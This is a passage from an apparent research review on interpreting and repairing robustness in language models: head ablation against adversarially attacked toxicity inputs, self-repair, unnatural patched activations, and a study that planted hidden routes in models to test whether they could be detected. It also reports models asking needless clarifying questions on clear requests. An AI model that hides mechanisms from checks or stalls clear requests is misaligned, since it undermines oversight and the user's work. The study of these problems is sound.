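Switching off two heads helped much more with attacked texts about some groups than others. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy rose 67 points overall, but 50 points for comments that mentioned Black people and 57.5 for comments that mentioned White people. It rose 90 points or more for comments about Hindus and about people with intellectual or learning disabilities, but each of those groups had fewer than 30 attacked comments. On ToxiGen, the gains were largest for statements about Native Americans (41 points in BERT and 43 in RoBERTa). Statements about Chinese people and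 people with disabilities had some of the smallest gains, as low as 9.8 points.

A repair that raises average accuracy could therefore leave some groups with much less protection. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the differences between groups as evidence that attacks exploit different heads for different groups. The differences could also arise because the mix of toxic and harmless texts varies by group. If switching off a head mainly makes the classifier label more texts as harmless, accuracy will improve less for groups with more toxic comments among the attacked texts.

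### Why one repair worked better than the other

Part of the contrast comes from which inputs the researchers used to test their repairs. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested theirs on texts that the classifiers had almost always got wrong, so accuracy could hardly fall. Labiosa and colleagues tested theirs on all the noisy problems, including those the models had already solved, so an adapter could break more answers than it fixed.

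The repairs also worked differently. Switching off a head removes a harmful signal without requiring the model to learn anything, whereas an adapter has to learn a correction that helps with noisy text without disturbing the rest of the computation. But removal can also fail. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to 31 points, apparently because the models needed the fragments of misspelt words to recover the words' meaning. Removing the typo neurons that Tsuji and colleagues found made models worse at reading clean text. Learned corrections can also succeed, as they did in the ToxiGen classifiers trained on attacked texts.

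The length of the answer may matter more. A classifier makes one decision, while a model solving a maths problem writes many tokens, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. If a repair adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, a one-token answer will fail 0.1% of the time, but a 200-token solution will fail about 18% of the time ($1 - 0.999^{200}$). When Labiosa and colleagues repeated their experiment on multiple-choice questions, the largest loss was 1.8 points and most changes were close to zero. The adapters therefore did less harm when answers were short, but they still were not a useful repair. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that many mechanistic studies of language models examine only the next token, so a repair that works in such a study may not work for longer answers.

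Repair can fail even when the task needs only a short answer. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), training a model's last four layers on text with character noise raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. With a learning rate ten times higher, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied a different failure that also involves short answers. Their models, from five families, often asked which item a user meant when only one fitted the request. In every family, moving the activation along a single direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of these needless questions into actions. Adapters trained only in the layers around that location met every criterion in Qwen2.5 3B, gave inconsistent results in Phi-4 and failed in the other three families, where the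 models also stopped asking some or all of the questions they should have asked. Adapters in all layers failed in Qwen but succeeded in nine of ten training runs in the other families. The researchers had written down two rules for predicting where the local adapters would work, and both made wrong predictions.

They had more success in Qwen with a correction that switched on only when probes indicated that the request was clear but the model was about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 requests, it cut failures from 86–95 to 16–24. A developer could similarly switch on an adapter only when a detector finds typos. This would protect clean questions, but it would not prevent the losses in Labiosa and colleagues' table, which occurred on noisy questions.

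## When can an explanation of robustness be trusted?

Researchers have to test the explanation itself, because a repair can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong, and a correct explanation may not lead to a repair. An explanation can also hold for the inputs they used to find it but fail when they change the wording, the sentence pattern or the measurement method.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

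XOR takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is. Both algorithms give the same answer for all four input pairs, but their intermediate steps differ, so looking inside a network ought to show which one it uses.

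Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could stand for, which gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to swapped activations exactly as each algorithm required. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

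The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, so a language model, which learns a huge range of tasks, might have fewer explanations for each, but nobody has shown this. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

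Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a model could accept several explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough to settle on a single explanation, because it could mean rejecting a completely different algorithm for having one extra neuron. Stricter tests could also require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

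For robustness, competing explanations matter when they predict different behavior on manipulated inputs, as the five routes to a 95% score did. For example, if only one of two circuits includes a head that reads "largest", they predict different results when a typo disables that head.

### When other components take over

Ablation can understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for its absence. For example, if heads A and B both add to the decision margin, and B, in a later layer, adds more when A's output is missing, then ablating A lowers the margin by less than A normally adds.

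| Switched off | A adds | B adds | Everything else adds | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | None |
| A | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A normally contributes 2.0, but switching it off lowers the total by only 0.5 because B makes up the other 1.5. As with redundant heads, testing A and B one at a time makes both look unimportant.

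In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this kind of self-repair in a language model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text and found it in models of different sizes and families, especially in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still detected some of what these heads did.

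Some of this compensation comes from components that normally work against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied how a model handles sentences with two names. Three heads copy the right name to the output, and two later heads lower the score of a name that the model is already about to predict. Switching off the three copying heads left the later heads with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads acted as backups through a different mechanism.

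Self-repair might also protect a model when a typo stops a head from working properly. These studies don't show that, because they switched heads off without changing the text. A researcher could test it by checking whether the same later heads change their output when a typo weakens an earlier one.

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe a circuit in which one part computes the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of those two alone breaks the circuit, so both look necessary, but removing them together leaves the answer intact. Testing components in groups as well as individually helps with both problems.

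### Activations that no input produces

Patching, like ablation, can put a model into a state it would never reach by reading text. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for almost any shape, swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce a point outside it. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS).

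An unnatural activation is harmless if it differs only in ways that later layers ignore, but it can also switch on a part of the network that real inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues built a small network with units P, Q and R that add up to a score, and the network answers "A" if the score is above zero. Real A inputs activate P or Q, while real B inputs activate nothing. When they added the average difference between A and B activations to a B activation, the answer changed to "A" as expected, but P and Q stayed at zero and the whole score came from R, which no real input activates. A researcher who saw only the answer would wrongly think the patch had confirmed how the network recognises A.

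Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect such cases in language models. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, designed to stay silent on every test prompt. They could tell which interventions had depended on these routes by switching them off again.

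Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted route. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC below 0.5 in every model, because these interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes.

Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially likely to find the planted routes. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted route for three of the four kinds of route. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

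Liu and Chen developed a better check. It keeps each later MLP neuron within its normal range for prompts with the same answer and measures how much of the decision margin disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 for those three kinds of route. In the three larger models, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 for the fourth kind, which kept every neuron within its normal range and made only their combination unusual.

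They then applied the check to the original models, without planted routes. It flagged none of the successful patches that replaced a whole activation, and at most 0.8% of those from other standard methods. But in Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successful agreement patches from a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. These results are reassuring about ordinary patching, but the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted routes that kept neurons in range, so it would probably miss similar natural ones.

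This is another reason to trust the evidence for Pythia-1b's agreement circuit, which came from swapping real activations, more than the single direction that DAS found in head 13.7. Lindsey and colleagues' multilingual experiments should also be interpreted with caution where they amplified features well beyond their normal strength. Even a patch from a real sentence mixes old and new activations in an unusual way, as Hu and colleagues showed by comparing patches with full rewrites.

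### One task, different circuits

A circuit found on one sentence pattern may not be the one the model uses for another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentences came from several templates, which formed two groups. Circuits within a group shared many connections, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. Sampling noise can't easily explain this, because it would have made circuits within each group differ too. The researchers also found that circuits varied by template in Pythia-160m and in two other tasks.

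Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They hoped that sparse training, which leaves a model with fewer active connections, would force the model to reuse one circuit, but found no strong evidence that it did.

Other results are more encouraging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that rate text. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 75% of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%, so the rewording made no more difference than a new sample would have. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the circuit for each paraphrase of a question had about 500 connections, and 66 of these appeared in every circuit. That suggests a common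 core, although the count comes from a single question.

The models that rated text were much larger than GPT-2 small, and only their instructions changed. Either difference could explain why their circuits were more stable. Comparing lists of connections is also a weak test of whether a circuit still works. Yao and colleagues tested this directly by intervening on one agreement circuit in many kinds of sentence. The circuit kept most of its effect except when an adverb came before the verb.

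A changing circuit can be evidence about the model as well as about the discovery method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, reports that models generalise better, for example to longer problems, when they use a consistent circuit across variants of a task. A model that uses a different circuit for each wording may therefore be less likely to handle a new wording. But this inference holds only if the discovery method did not cause the instability.

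### Scores that depend on the measurement

Researchers often summarise the quality of a circuit as its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit can produce alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the decision margin, averaged over many inputs. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. If the margins are 4.0, 3.2 and 0, faithfulness is 80%. The same work also measures completeness: ablating a complete circuit should do as much damage as ablating the whole model.

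A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the parts of the model outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-evaluated a well-known circuit for sentences with two names. Its faithfulness changed when the researchers ablated connections instead of whole components. It was lower when they replaced the ablated activations with activations from other prompts instead of averages, and it rose when they computed the averages from more prompts. A faithfulness of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, and scores for two circuits are comparable only if both were tested the same way.

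The choice of discovery method matters even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two automatic methods for finding circuits to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the same task, circuits from the two methods had an overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

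Ablating these circuits usually lowered accuracy more than ablating random components of the same number and type, so the circuits mattered. But they were not specific to their tasks. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit, and with the other method the difference was 5.4 points. Many of the components were MLPs that the models needed for everything. The circuits that Li and Subramani built from individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

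The typo neurons that Tsuji and colleagues identified had the same weakness, because most of the models depended on them about as much for clean text as for misspelt text.

### Testing an explanation on something new

A robustness explanation should work for manipulations that researchers did not use to find it. If they identified a head using swapped letters, they can test it on scanning errors and missing letters. Barez and colleagues also recommend testing whether an intervention has a consistent effect across paraphrases. If $s$ is the effect on one version of a question, the consistency for that question is

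$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{mean}(s^2)}$$

Suppose switching off a head lowers the margin by 2 in each of four paraphrases. The variance is 0 and the consistency is 1. If it instead lowers the margin by 4 in two paraphrases and by 0 in the others, the average effect is still 2, but the consistency is 0.5. The average alone doesn't show that switching off the head has no effect on the margin in half the paraphrases.

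Predicting results in advance is a harder test of an explanation. Zavattari and colleagues had two rules for predicting where a repair would work, and both failed this test. Tests on small samples are easier to pass by chance, as He and colleagues found with false claims about circuits.

Agreement between methods is most convincing when they have different weaknesses, as patching and brief fine-tuning do. Both gave evidence of a shared mechanism for filler-gap constructions in Pythia models. Two methods that rely on gradients could agree because they make the same error.

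Researchers can also ask whether an explanation found in one model applies to another. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to compare two models without first working out how either solves the task:

1. Make a variant of one model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Measure whether the original model's representations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the other model.
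3. Repeat with many variants of both models.

If the models use the same algorithm, each should be as close to the other as to its own variants, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva used models with known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had 100 models for each of six algorithms, and every model was at least 96% accurate. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one model that sorted the list and one that counted duplicates averaged 0.01. On sentences with two names, pairs of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 for pairs of GPT-2 models and 0.92 for pairs of Pythia models.

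The result for the Pythia family suggests that researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. But the first step requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in finding the circuit would affect the comparison. Sun and Toneva did not use misspelt or reworded sentences, and two models with the same algorithm for clean text could still handle typos differently.

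### Circuits with proven guarantees

All these tests use a limited number of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit matches its model for every input in a region, such as all the images that differ from an original by at most a small amount per pixel. For a circuit $C$ in a network $G$, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

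where $\delta$ is the largest difference in output they allow. They join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. Starting with the whole network, they remove one component at a time and keep it out only if the proof still succeeds.

The table compares the search with proofs to an ordinary search, which checks only sampled images before removing a component. All the circuits from the search with proofs matched the network throughout the region. The middle column shows how many circuits from the ordinary search did.

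| Images | Time, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that matched throughout | Time, search with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runways) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The proven circuits were at most about a quarter larger. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works for any values the other components take on inputs in a region, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of ablation. This proof took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

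The results show how misleading sampled tests can be, but the networks were small image classifiers, and verification programs can't yet handle large language models. The guarantee also covers only agreement between the circuit and the network, so if the network misclassifies an altered image, a faithful circuit will too.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a cheaper guarantee, which they tested on GPT-2 small as well as image models. It concerns the examples that researchers use to find a circuit. They run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep the components that it selects almost every time. With 99.9% confidence, each of these components would stay in the circuit after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

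$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here $p$ is the probability of leaving out each example, and $\tau$ is the share of subsets in which the method must select the component. Reusing computations kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were equally accurate on the original kinds of prompt.

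The guarantee can be very narrow. With the main settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one changed example. The largest value Anani and colleagues report is 59, which the formula implies requires leaving out about 99% of the examples each time and therefore a large dataset. Even that guarantee would not cover replacing thousands of clean questions with misspelt ones. A stable circuit can also be wrong if the discovery method makes the same mistake on every subset.

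### A checklist for claims that "component X makes the model robust"

1. Which model, manipulations and kinds of sentence did the researchers test? The claim applies to those until someone tests others.
2. Did they intervene on X, or only observe that its activity changed?
3. Did switching off X harm manipulated inputs more than clean ones, and more than switching off random components of the same kind?
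4. Did they also switch off X together with other components that might replace it or cancel its effect?
5. Did the patched activations come from real inputs, or from a learned direction or an amplified feature?
6. Does the result hold with a different ablation, and with a method that has different weaknesses?
7. Did they choose X and write down their predictions before testing new wordings and manipulations?
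8. Which other mechanism would give the same results, and on what input would it predict a different answer?
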